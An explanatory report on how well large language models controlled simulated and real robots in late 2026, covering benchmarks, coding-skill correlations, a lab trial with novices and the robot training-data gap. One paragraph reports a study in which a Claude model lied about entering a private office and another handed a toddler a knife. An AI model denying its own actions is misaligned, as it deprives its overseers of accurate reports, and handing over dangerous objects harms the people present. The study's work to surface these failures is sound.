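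With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the agent succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on CaP-Bench, a set of seven tasks with one or two simulated arms, compared with 82.6% for programs written by a human expert. One task is to fit a nut over a peg, which is similar to the puzzle-piece task that Astra failed. Earlier systems with coding agents succeeded in 0 to 9% of attempts at this task, while Opus 5 succeeded in all 100. The earlier systems had to use a fixed set of ready-made commands that gave them no force readings. Opus 5 could read the force sensor, so it wrote a program that used the readings to guide the nut onto the peg.

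The agent made most of its own tools this way. In about 97% of attempts, it wrote programs that took measurements from the sensors, for example by using a depth camera to calculate an object's coordinates. In half of the attempts, it wrote control programs that adjusted or stopped a movement in response to sensor readings. One such program opened a drawer in short pulls, checking after each pull that the gripper still held the handle. In another attempt, the gripper knocked over a ketchup bottle. The agent detected this from the gap between the gripper's fingers and a new image, measured how the bottle was lying, picked it up and stood it in the basket.

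The second benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, takes LIBERO's tasks and changes the positions of the objects or the task itself. Some VLAs mostly fail on the altered tasks. π0, an early model from Physical Intelligence, succeeds more than 90% of the time on the original tasks and 0% on the altered ones. π0.5 averaged 12.8% on six of the eight groups of altered tasks. Opus 5 scored 87.0% on all eight without seeing any demonstrations. It had no practised movements to repeat, so if a bowl was ten centimetres away from its original position, it only had to calculate a different number.

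The results are weaker on longer jobs. On RoboCasa365, which has 50 kitchen tasks for a mobile robot, Opus 5 succeeded 39.4% of the time. The best trained policy in the comparison, a version of the VLA GR00T N1.5, succeeded 51.1% of the time, but unlike Opus 5, it had built up experience before the evaluation. Without that experience, GR00T N1.5 succeeded 15.1% of the time overall. Trained policies had trouble with unfamiliar tasks here too. On multi-step tasks of kinds held out of the benchmark's pretraining data, GR00T N1.5 without the earlier experience succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 28.1% for Opus 5.

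Chu and colleagues examined 413 failures and attributed 58% of them to unclear success criteria or undocumented machine behaviour. For example, the benchmark required a drawer to be opened by more than 140 mm, but the agent sometimes stopped at 62 to 136 mm, as a person might well have done. Another 18% involved the robot's physical limits, such as when an object was almost as wide as the gripper. The remaining 24% were the agent's own mistakes, such as letting go of an object before the arm had arrived.

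This all happened in simulation, and simulated time paused while the agent was thinking. The simulated sensors were also cleaner than real ones. Real depth cameras often have trouble with glass and shiny metal, which would affect an agent that relies on measured coordinates more than one that estimates positions from images. Still, because the agent solved the tasks by programming, the result is the best evidence among this section's experiments that digital skill carries over to physical tasks.

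### From October to December

On 20 October, the testing platform RoboColiseum published a comparison of four general models in simulation, according to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026). All four used the same software to control the robot. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra second with 75.99%, effectively a tie. GPT-6.1 Sol was third and Gemini 4 Argon last.

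The general models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space. On general manipulation, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, all four did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a prompt to hold it by the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The model surely already had the knowledge that pots have handles for lifting, but it didn't apply it until prompted.

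RoboColiseum also tested the control software with parts removed. When the model got no feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, its success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and it needed about twice as many decisions. Without a record of its earlier actions, Astra could still pick up a block, but in two of four layouts it then repeated the same failed attempt to put the block in a box.

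Later that month, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) described tests by the data company Toloka on a real two-armed robot. When Astra used the camera images to direct the arms itself, it picked out the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from preset motions, using a text description of the scene, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier version of the test. Giving a model simpler commands to choose from doesn't always help, because they may not include the movement it needs.

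In XDOF's November tests on real robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled GPT-6 Astra's success rate. The tests called for 30 attempts at each of the 16 tasks, or 480 in all, so chance can't explain the gain. 量子位 reports that the new model also tied a knot in a rope, which no AI model had done in these tests before. Some other tasks, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach or tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, require physical reasoning. XDOF expects models to reach the top of the scale soon.

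General language models have overtaken every dedicated robot policy in at least one ranking, Playground's index, where they hold the first two places. Their skill at controlling robots has lately been growing faster than their skill at coding. Nine of the top ten policies in the index came out in the three months to late November.

### A humanoid in the laundry room

In October, Artificial Analysis previewed a benchmark in which language models control real robot arms in its laboratory. In November it released the simulated humanoid benchmark, which uses a Unitree G1, the same type of robot that no model could get to stand up in July. The simulated robot has a camera in its head and two three-fingered hands.

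GPT-6.2 Astra led with a score of 71.0, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. The score gives partial credit, so the rates of full success were lower, at 61%, 43% and 41% of episodes respectively. Astra got perfect scores for playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without hitting a package.

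Housework went much worse. Across all the models, the robot succeeded in putting one dish from a table into the dishwasher rack in five of 90 episodes. When the task was to move everything from a chair into a washing machine, no model finished with even one item in the drum.

Capabilities can be jagged even within robotics. Most people would find loading a washing machine easier than sight-reading a melody on a keyboard, but the reverse can be true for a language model controlling a robot. The melody is mostly a digital problem, because once the model has worked out which keys to press and where they are, each press is a short movement to a fixed point. Loading dishes or laundry takes more physical skill, since a dish has to go between the prongs of a rack at the right angle and a crumpled shirt has no fixed shape to calculate.

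Walking to a goal is a very different task from getting up off the floor, which the G1 couldn't do in July, so the November result isn't necessarily a dramatic advance. In July, the robot started collapsed on the floor, and the models had to coordinate its joints themselves or create a policy that could. Walking policies for the G1 are common, and a model using one mainly has to choose a direction. A fair comparison would test the November models on the July task.

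*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., December 2026) tested whether good behaviour carries over too. The researchers put five Claude models through six everyday situations, first in written descriptions and then while controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected it had.

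Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often robots would misbehave in real homes. They attribute much of the problem to the models' poor understanding of their surroundings. A model that correctly answers that toddlers shouldn't have knives can still hand one over if it misjudges what it is holding or who is in front of it. Such misjudgments can't fully explain the denials about the office, since those models had some understanding of where they had been.

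### What changed between July and November

In July, the best model completed 5.5% of LIBERO's tasks under direct control. A few months later, Opus 5 completed 87.0% of LIBERO-PRO's. Almost everything besides the model had also changed, so the two scores don't show how much language models improved at using a robot arm. Opus 5 had a depth camera and could write programs that measured distances and reacted to forces. The July models had to estimate distances from ordinary images and choose every movement separately.

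Comparisons that change only one thing are more informative:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a cursor that reports distances | Mythos Preview on ten LIBERO tasks (Berman and colleagues) | 6% → 32% |
| Replacing Sonnet 5 with Opus 5 | Workspace and one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks (Chu and colleagues) | 24% → 72.5% |
| Letting GPT-6 Astra reason for longer | The same workspace and tasks (Chu and colleagues) | 62.5% → 69% |
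| Replacing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 tasks on real arms (量子位) | 19.6% → 41.2% |

The first comparison shows that better tools can multiply a model's success rate without any change to the model. Another team's results from September are consistent with this. Le Fil Robotique's *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 77.8% on LIBERO-PRO with tools for measuring depth and suggesting grasps, while GPT-6 Astra scored 61.1% with camera images alone.

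The interface also matters in subtler ways. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) finds that Astra does worse when it sets joint angles than when it specifies where the gripper should go. A gripper position corresponds to something visible in the image, whereas the right angle for an elbow joint depends on all the other joints. Astra also did better when it could choose how many movements to make before looking again. Many benchmarks stop a robot after a fixed number of steps, which suits a policy that never pauses to recover from a mistake. These limits made Astra look considerably less capable than it was.

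But better tools are only part of the explanation, because models with the same tools performed very differently. In Chu and colleagues' workspace, Sonnet 5 solved a quarter of the tasks and Opus 5 nearly three-quarters. Better spatial reasoning is a plausible reason for the gap. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) attributes the failures of earlier general models to a poor grasp of space and difficulty correcting their actions as they went. Newer models already showed signs of improvement in July, when Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so the newer models must have been getting information from the images that the descriptions left out.

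Better programming or greater persistence could also explain the difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Letting Opus 5 take 200 turns instead of 100 raised its success rate on these tasks from 50% to 70%.

The last possibility is that developers have started to train their general models on robot data. OpenAI once closed its robotics team because robot data was too expensive, but according to 机器之心 it now plans to make humanoid robots, which would give it a reason to train on such data. If GPT-6 Astra learned from recordings of robot arms, then some of its skill comes from that training and did not carry over from digital tasks.

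Chu and colleagues' results count somewhat against hidden robot training as the main explanation. In their workspace, Opus 5 scored 72.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 75%, slightly above Astra's 69%, so the ability doesn't depend on anything unique to OpenAI's training. Anthropic could also have added robot data, since its statement about making no special effort on robotics dates from June and concerned earlier models. But an agent that measures a scene and calculates where to move doesn't need robot recordings to learn those skills, because programmers have written about them at length. The case for hidden robot training is stronger where a model steers real arms by eye, as in XDOF's tests.

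### Why the scores don't line up

GPT-6 Astra's scores on robot tasks ranged from 0% to 95% in a single autumn. It put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but never finished *VICTR*'s sorting task. A top rank also doesn't imply frequent success. Astra led RoboDojo's ranking for a while, yet it succeeded on fewer than half of the RoboDojo tasks that Galbot selected, even with help from π0.5.

The less capable system can also get the higher score when the tests differ. Opus 5's 99.0% on CaP-Bench is more than twice GPT-6.2 Astra's 41.2% with XDOF's robots, but Opus 5 worked in simulation, with the clock stopped while it was thinking, on tasks that human-written programs already solved most of the time. XDOF's tasks involve real cloth and rope. GPT-6.2 Astra spread out a real T-shirt but failed to put simulated laundry into a machine. This doesn't show that real cloth is easier to handle, because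 the robots, hands and tasks were all different.

Two scores are hard to compare without knowing whether the robot was real, whether time stopped while the model was thinking, what the model could measure, and whether a trained policy handled the contact or the walking. A difference in any of these can affect a score more than a generation of progress in the models. For example, the cursor that reported distances made Mythos Preview about five times as successful, while two months of work by OpenAI roughly doubled Astra's success with XDOF's robots.

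## Does skill at digital tasks predict success at physical ones?

Language models that are better at coding are usually also better at controlling robots. In November 2026, Playground compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their coding scores and their ratings for robot control. This means that if you pick two of the models at random, the one that codes better will also control robots better roughly four times out of five.

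The coding scores are averages over 13 independent benchmarks. The robot ratings come from Playground's own Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from several robot benchmarks. Playground's business is evaluating robot models, so it benefits when progress in robotics looks dramatic. But the top two models in its index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, also came first and second on an outside test, the simulated humanoid benchmark from Artificial Analysis.

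The correlation is based on only 21 models, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.9. Several of the models are also successive versions from the same company, so they amount to fewer than 21 independent cases.

### What the rating points mean

The index works much like a chess rating. If one system's rating is D points above another's, its odds of getting the higher score when both take the same benchmark are:

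odds = 10^(D/400)

Two systems with equal ratings have even odds of getting the higher score. A 400-point lead raises the odds to 10 to 1, so the stronger system should score higher about 91% of the time.

Playground then drew a trend line through the 13 models released before October to predict a model's robot rating from its coding scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points above the line, so its odds of outscoring any given rival are about nine times what its coding scores predict (10^(382/400) ≈ 9). If the trend predicted an even match, GPT-6.2 Astra would win about 90% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above the line, which triples its odds and would give it a 75% chance of winning such a match.

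The odds are of one model outscoring another by any margin, so nine times the odds doesn't mean nine times as many finished tasks. A model that completes 42% of a benchmark's tasks outscores both one that completes 40% and one that completes none.

GPT-6.2 Astra is well above the trend whichever coding benchmark is used. Playground redrew the trend line separately for each benchmark, and the model was about 400 to 550 points above the line on every benchmark that listed it. Earlier models were typically within 90 to 160 points of the line.

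### Why good coders might make good robot controllers

Coding skill may directly improve robot control, because many models control robots by writing programs. Or a common cause, such as larger models and more training, may improve both separately. Playground believes that AI companies have also trained their newest models specifically for robots. That would explain why some recent models are above the trend, but not why the trend exists.

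Programming skill matters in some set-ups. Chu and colleagues' agents wrote their own measuring programs in almost every attempt, and a model that can't write a working program can't use a robot that way. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten models on 1,000 cases, ranging from answering questions about images to controlling simulated robot arms. Alibaba's Qwen-Max made 200 attempts at a test in which the arm has to achieve five goals in a row. In 95 of them, its program had a syntax error and couldn't carry out the intended movements.

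But working code was rarely enough. Across all ten models, 65 of the 100 attempts at the five goals had a code error. The model later got its code to run in 62 of these, but achieved all five goals in only three. Another 30 attempts had no code error, and 24 of them still failed.

Models can also control robots without writing programs. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had a vision-and-language model command one small movement at a time, such as moving forward by 12.2 mm, which ordinary software then carried out. With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model chosen partly for its speed, the system completed 66.7% of LIBERO-PRO's tasks in their original form. CaP-X, in which GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 wrote programs, completed at most 13.3%. On a real arm, the *MotorMind* system put objects into a bowl or box in 95% of attempts, including many in which a person moved or replaced the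 object partway through.

Programming may still be a good way to control a robot, despite CaP-X's low score. Opus 5 also wrote programs in Chu and colleagues' workspace, and it did far better there on LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks. The tools and feedback available to the model evidently matter more than whether it writes code. In MotorMind, the robot could succeed without any program from the model, so coding skill can't fully explain skill with robots.

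A common cause is hard to rule out because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two improving skills would be correlated across models of different ages. Researchers could test whether scores on an unrelated subject, such as law, predict robot ratings as well as coding scores do. If so, coding would have no special role.

Playground partly attempted this by also accounting for each model's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability. GPT-6.2 Astra was still 362 points above the trend, and Fable 5.2 was 186 above. But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the index, two of which test coding, so adjusting for the index can't cleanly separate coding from general ability.

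### Did the newest models train on robots?

Two pairs of models show that something besides coding improved in OpenAI's models. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the robot rating rose by 317 points. Between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Although the two newer models are almost level at coding, GPT-6.2 Astra is far above the trend and Gemini 4 Carbon is close to it.

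Training on robot tasks would produce this pattern, but so could better spatial reasoning. Coding benchmarks don't measure spatial reasoning directly, and none of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index is specifically about it. Williams linked GPT-6 Astra's skill with robots to a jump in spatial reasoning. Further gains in spatial reasoning could have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating without much effect on its coding. Playground concedes that public results aren't enough to determine the cause.

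OpenAI could settle much of this by disclosing what robot data it used. Without that, outside researchers could test the models on a robot with an invented body and unusual controls. Skill learned mostly from recordings of common robot arms should drop sharply on such a robot, whereas better spatial reasoning should still help. Researchers could also test the same models with and without permission to write programs. If the models that code best lost their advantage without programs, that would be good evidence that the advantage came from coding skill.

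For now, a mixture of coding skill and general improvement best explains the overall trend. Robot training is also a plausible explanation, but the argument for it depends on ruling out alternatives, and Playground hasn't ruled out better spatial reasoning.

### Do tests of physical understanding predict control?

Coding scores may miss part of what a robot controller needs, and questions about physical situations might measure it. Li and colleagues wrote 240 such questions before building MotorMind. They asked six models to look at images from a robot's work and choose the next kind of action, judge whether the last action had made progress, or decide whether a step was complete.

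GPT-6 Astra did best, with 60% on choosing actions, 76% on judging progress and 83% on recognising completion. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 36%, 55% and 65%. Every model scored lowest on choosing actions, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because the questions had different sets of possible answers. The pattern fits the common experience of seeing that something has gone wrong without knowing how to fix it.

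We can't tell from this test whether these scores predict how well a model controls a robot, because Li and colleagues report robot results for only one of the six models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In some runs they replaced it with GPT-6 Sol, which raised success on the original LIBERO-PRO tasks from 66.7% to 83.3%, but GPT-6 Sol hadn't answered the questions. The failures suggest a looser connection, since the robot often failed because the model decided too early that it had finished, a mistake the questions test for. But the most common error was picking out the wrong object or place.

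Huang and colleagues provide a better comparison, because all ten of their models answered spatial questions and also controlled simulated robots. The planning tasks in between include household jobs in which the model chooses actions from a list and has to meet every condition of the goal. Six of the models show the range:

| Model | Spatial questions correct | Planning tasks completed | Manipulation tasks completed |
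|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.6% | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-27B | 48.0% | 19.1% | 11.0% |

Across all ten models, the rank correlation between spatial questions and manipulation is about 0.50, well below Playground's 0.81 for coding. Most of the gap comes from one model, Qwen-Max, which came third on the spatial questions and last at manipulation. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.82. Ten models are too few to trust either figure. Qwen-Max's many syntax errors suggest that poor coding partly caused its low manipulation score, so its spatial understanding may be better than that score implies.

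A model with good spatial understanding can still fail at physical tasks. Eight of the planning tasks required the model to make a simulated body sit down, and all ten models failed every time. On one couch, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek's model moved the body into place, gave the command to sit, reported that it was seated and stopped, but the simulator's check showed that it wasn't. In a manipulation task, DeepSeek's model moved a gripper to within 2.8 mm of its target, but four later checks showed that the gripper wasn't holding the ball. RoboColiseum's October comparison, reported by 新智元, showed the same gap between spatial understanding and manipulation.

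### Teaching a model to answer better

A correlation can't show whether improving a model's answers would also improve its control of a robot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *VLM4VLA*. They added the same small component to each of nine vision-and-language models, then trained them on the same robot recordings to control robots. Most had one to ten billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models.

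In Calvin, the simulator that Huang and colleagues used for their five-goal test, models that scored better on general questions about images made better robot policies. In two other simulators, these scores had no apparent relationship to robot performance. The smallest model, Kosmos-2, came last in Calvin but first in SimplerEnv, where it succeeded 60.4% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then gave some models extra training before the robot training. One kind improved a model's ability to point to places in an image by about 20%, and another improved its score on a test of spatial understanding by about 15%. None of them led to a better robot policy, and most made the policy slightly worse.

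Yet the models' original training on images and text helped a lot. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies without it, performance collapsed in Calvin and SimplerEnv. This is some of the clearest evidence that digital training can improve physical performance, at least in simulation. It also suggests that question-and-answer tests poorly measure whatever carries over.

Part of the problem seems to be in the vision encoder, the part of the model that converts an image into numbers for the rest of the network. A caption can leave out the exact angle of a spoon, but a robot needs that angle to pick the spoon up reliably. When Zhang and colleagues kept the encoder fixed during robot training, one model's success rate in SimplerEnv fell from 46.8% to 25.5%. In another experiment, they first trained the encoder on real images paired with robot movements, then kept it fixed during the final training,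 and success rose from 27.6% to 45.7%.

These results are about small models that need robot training before they can control a robot. The largest general models of late 2026 can control a robot arm without the user training them first, and they may already get more of the relevant details from an image. Better spatial reasoning may therefore help them, but a high score on spatial questions isn't enough to show that a model will control a robot well.

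### Does robot training weaken other abilities?

Training on robot movements can also damage abilities a model already had. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found that VLAs don't fully keep the language ability of the models they are built from. They did worse when an instruction used an unfamiliar word for an action or contained a negation. Training one VLA, π0, on reworded instructions generally helped, but its performance still dropped severely when the wording changed. Magma, which was trained on language and images alongside robot data, performed best with unfamiliar action words.

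A robot policy may lose some of its ability to follow instructions because nothing in its training rewards using them, rather than because the training damages that ability. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, trained two copies of a policy on LIBERO, one with the written instructions and one with them hidden. The first succeeded in 96.2% of attempts and the second in 92.3%. The starting scene in these tests usually reveals the task, so a policy can learn which movement goes with which scene without using the instructions.

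This suggests fixing the problem by including examples where the same scene comes with different instructions, and by keeping ordinary language and image tasks in the training. A large general model may lose little if robot recordings are only a small part of its training data. GPT-6.2 Astra's coding scores rose along with its robot rating, so if OpenAI did train it on robot data, that didn't obviously hurt its coding.

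### When people supply the hands

A robot can fail because of its gripper as well as its model. One way to rule out the gripper is to have a language model advise a person, who has dexterous hands. Anthropic's Project Fetch did something similar with a robot dog, but the hardest work was still mostly on a computer.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in how to use language models. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The researchers who assessed the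 results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any individual task when the researchers counted every participant.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining results across tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a harm) to 2.62 times.

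The models of the time looked much more impressive on written tests, where they outperformed experts in biological knowledge, planning laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. The researchers chose which models to provide partly based on such tests. When planning the trial, they assumed that language models would raise completion of the core tasks from 18.8% to 40.4%.

Physical skills that are hard to put into words may explain only part of the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model, and it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a paragraph. But the researchers had also expected growing cells to be difficult for this reason, and more than half of the people without language models managed it. Some of the trouble was digital, because the models often gave wrong answers in a task that involved analysing DNA sequences,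 and a novice may not have known enough to notice. The novices also had to decide what to ask, which experts do in most benchmarks.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial couldn't measure a modest effect. If language models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is evidence against a very large benefit for novices using the models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. It provides little evidence about how much today's models would help, or how much the older ones helped people with laboratory experience.

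### When a model plans the experiment

Trained scientists may benefit more from a model. Hong and colleagues contrast their results with several studies in which AI "co-scientists" helped trained researchers work faster. They suggest expertise may explain the difference, since an expert can ask a precise question, recognise a bad answer and combine a good one with other knowledge.

Gao and colleagues went further by letting an agent run the experiments without human help. Their system, HexaAnything, plans the work, chooses tools, checks the results and revises its procedure if something goes wrong. It completed physics experiments in PhyBench, a simulated laboratory that leaves out much of what makes a real one difficult. The same system also completed most of a set of tabletop tasks with a real two-armed robot.

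Directing an experiment is a different skill from controlling a robot. The director has to choose a useful experiment and interpret the result, and can often take minutes or hours over each decision. A robot's controller has to set the gripper's next movement, and a delay can make the robot drop a glass. A technician told to fill a tube also knows how to hold it and will usually notice if it is cracked, but a robot needs a policy or model that can handle those details.

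Laboratory machines that move measured amounts of liquid between fixed positions remove most of the uncertainty from the physical task. A model that can write a correct program for such a machine could run many experiments even if it is bad at picking up a shirt. Its coding and science scores may therefore be a reasonable guide to how useful it will be for that kind of work, but a much poorer one when it has to handle unfamiliar objects itself.

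## Is a shortage of training data what holds robots back?

Many roboticists think robots lag behind language models because they have much less to learn from. The argument has three premises:

1. Language models became capable by training on a vast amount of text that people had already written.
2. A robot needs a record of physical action on a similar scale, pairing what a robot senses with how it moves.
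3. No such record exists.

If all three are true, robots will lag until someone makes the record.

Potter (2026) makes the case for the first premise in *How to Train Your Robot*. The datasets behind language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and the biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). But the newest models' progress in mathematics and coding also came from practising on problems that a program could mark. A robot might therefore manage with less recorded data if practice took little time and money.

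### How long is 100,000 years?

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-and-language model.

It is easy to get a similar figure for text alone. Suppose a model trains on 11 trillion words, and a person reads 238 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult:

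11,000,000,000,000 ÷ 238 ≈ 46 billion minutes ≈ 770 million hours ≈ 88,000 years

This reader never sleeps. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need three times as long.

The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of data and had taken a little less than a year to collect. He concluded that, at that rate, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. His estimate assumes that nobody collects data faster, but companies already do, mostly by recording people instead of robots.

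Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced one such collection in November 2025. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a larger one from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which has released a tenth of it. Collections from real robots are much smaller. Xiaomi (2026) recorded its robots in people's homes. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of public datasets, of which ABC-130K has the most hours.

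| Collection | What it records | Hours | Hours of reading per recorded hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K, 2026 (Ye and colleagues) | Real robots | 3,591 | 210,000 |
| In-house robot data, July 2026 (Xiaomi) | Real robots | 7,200 | 110,000 |
| GEN-0 training data, November 2025 (Generalist) | People wearing sensors | 270,000 | 2,900 |
| GEN-1 training data, April 2026 (Generalist) | People wearing sensors | 500,000 | 1,500 |
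| Human-1M, November 2026 (O’Shei) | People, with head and hand tracking | 1,000,000 | 770 |

In November 2025, Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours of training data a week. At that pace, the company would take about 1,500 years to reach 770 million hours.

Hours of reading and hours of movement can't be compared directly, though. The reader gets through 14,280 words in an hour, and few can be predicted from the word before. A robot that receives 50 commands a second gets 180,000 in an hour, but most are almost identical to the previous one.

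By contrast, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models of the time had trained on, according to Scientific American. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours to see it, so the language model is still ahead by about 44,000 to 1 when the data is measured in hours.

Neither unit measures how much a robot can learn from the data. At a panel held in August by the news site Huxiu (虎嗅), Peng Pai, a co-founder of the Chinese robotics company 酷哇科技, said that a robot may learn almost nothing from driving 100 km along a nearly empty road, but a single plastic bag at a busy market crossing may reveal that its laser sensor and cameras give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. He added that the industry's targets of a million hours or more are often just conversions from language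 models' token counts, so nobody can yet confirm or refute them. The 100,000-year gap is the same kind of conversion, and it shows that little physical action has been recorded, but not how much is needed.

### Where robot data comes from

Ye and colleagues rank data sources partly by how closely they match what a robot does. In general, the easier a source is to expand, the less closely it matches and the more it leaves out.

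Teleoperation gives a very complete record, with the exact commands that moved the robot and what its sensors detected as a result. But eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data, as Goldberg has pointed out, and each hour takes a robot, an operator and someone to put the objects back. Operators also tend to work slowly, because their view is poor, there is a delay, and they often can't feel force. A robot with different joints may not be able to use the recordings directly.

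People can instead do a task themselves while holding or wearing sensors. A common device is a handheld gripper with a camera, which records the gripper's path and when it closes. Generalist uses wearable pincers called "data hands", which capture small movements and images, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. People can take such devices almost anywhere and work at a natural speed. The recordings don't include a robot's joint positions, so software has to calculate how a particular arm could follow the same path.

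Ordinary video is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry. But video doesn't record forces, and exact three-dimensional movements are hard to recover from a flat image. Goldberg thought nobody would solve that problem in the foreseeable future.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used standard software to estimate hand positions in about 20,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. The estimates were noisy, but training on them made a robot with human-like hands much better at delicate tasks. Paxton (2026) explains in *Ep#102* that first-person video like this has become popular because it is cheap to collect and covers a wide range of real tasks. However, the video contains no information about a robot's motors and their limits.

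Preparing the footage costs more than filming it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed expert's estimate of about 100 yuan to film an hour and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare it for robot training. At those prices, preparing 770 million hours would cost roughly $55–77 billion. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports how much venture capitalists had put into humanoid robot start-ups in 2026 by late November, and preparing the footage would cost about five or six times that. A record on this scale would be expensive but not unthinkable. Finding 770 million hours of sufficiently different things to film might be harder than paying to prepare them.

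Simulation produces training data without filming. Once someone has built the simulated objects and tasks, computers can run many attempts in parallel and automatically record every contact and success. This works well for locomotion. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs. The policy could then control real robots without further training.

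The simulation gap is much worse for manipulation. Goldberg gives the example of a robot carrying a glass of water, and some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Two fingers press on opposite sides of the glass, each with force N. Friction can hold the glass up only if

2μN ≥ W

where W is the glass's weight and μ measures how well the surfaces grip each other. Suppose the glass weighs 4 newtons. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, each finger has to press with at least 4 newtons, so the policy might learn to press with 5. If the real glass is wet and μ is only 0.3, each finger needs about 6.7 newtons, and the robot drops the glass.

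Real contact is hard to calculate because fingertips deform and friction changes as surfaces slide. Goldberg says that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Developers can vary the friction at random during training so that the policy learns a firmer grip, but a grip firm enough to hold a wet glass might crush a paper cup.

Another approach is to train a model to predict how a scene will look a moment later, and often the movement that causes the change. Such a model can learn from video that has no record of a robot's commands. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes one trained on 50,000 hours of human video and then on robot data. On a simulated benchmark, the model succeeded 92% of the time when the test scenes were as tidy as those in training, but 69% when they varied at random. A predicted video can also look convincing even when the forces it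 implies are wrong.

Finally, a robot can learn from its own practice, which shows the mistakes its policy makes and what happens after them. The QT-Opt project collected 580,000 grasping attempts in about 800 hours, but all for the same task. Practice is also slower for a robot than for a coding agent, because a coding agent can rerun a failed program immediately, while someone has to clean up after a robot that drops a glass.

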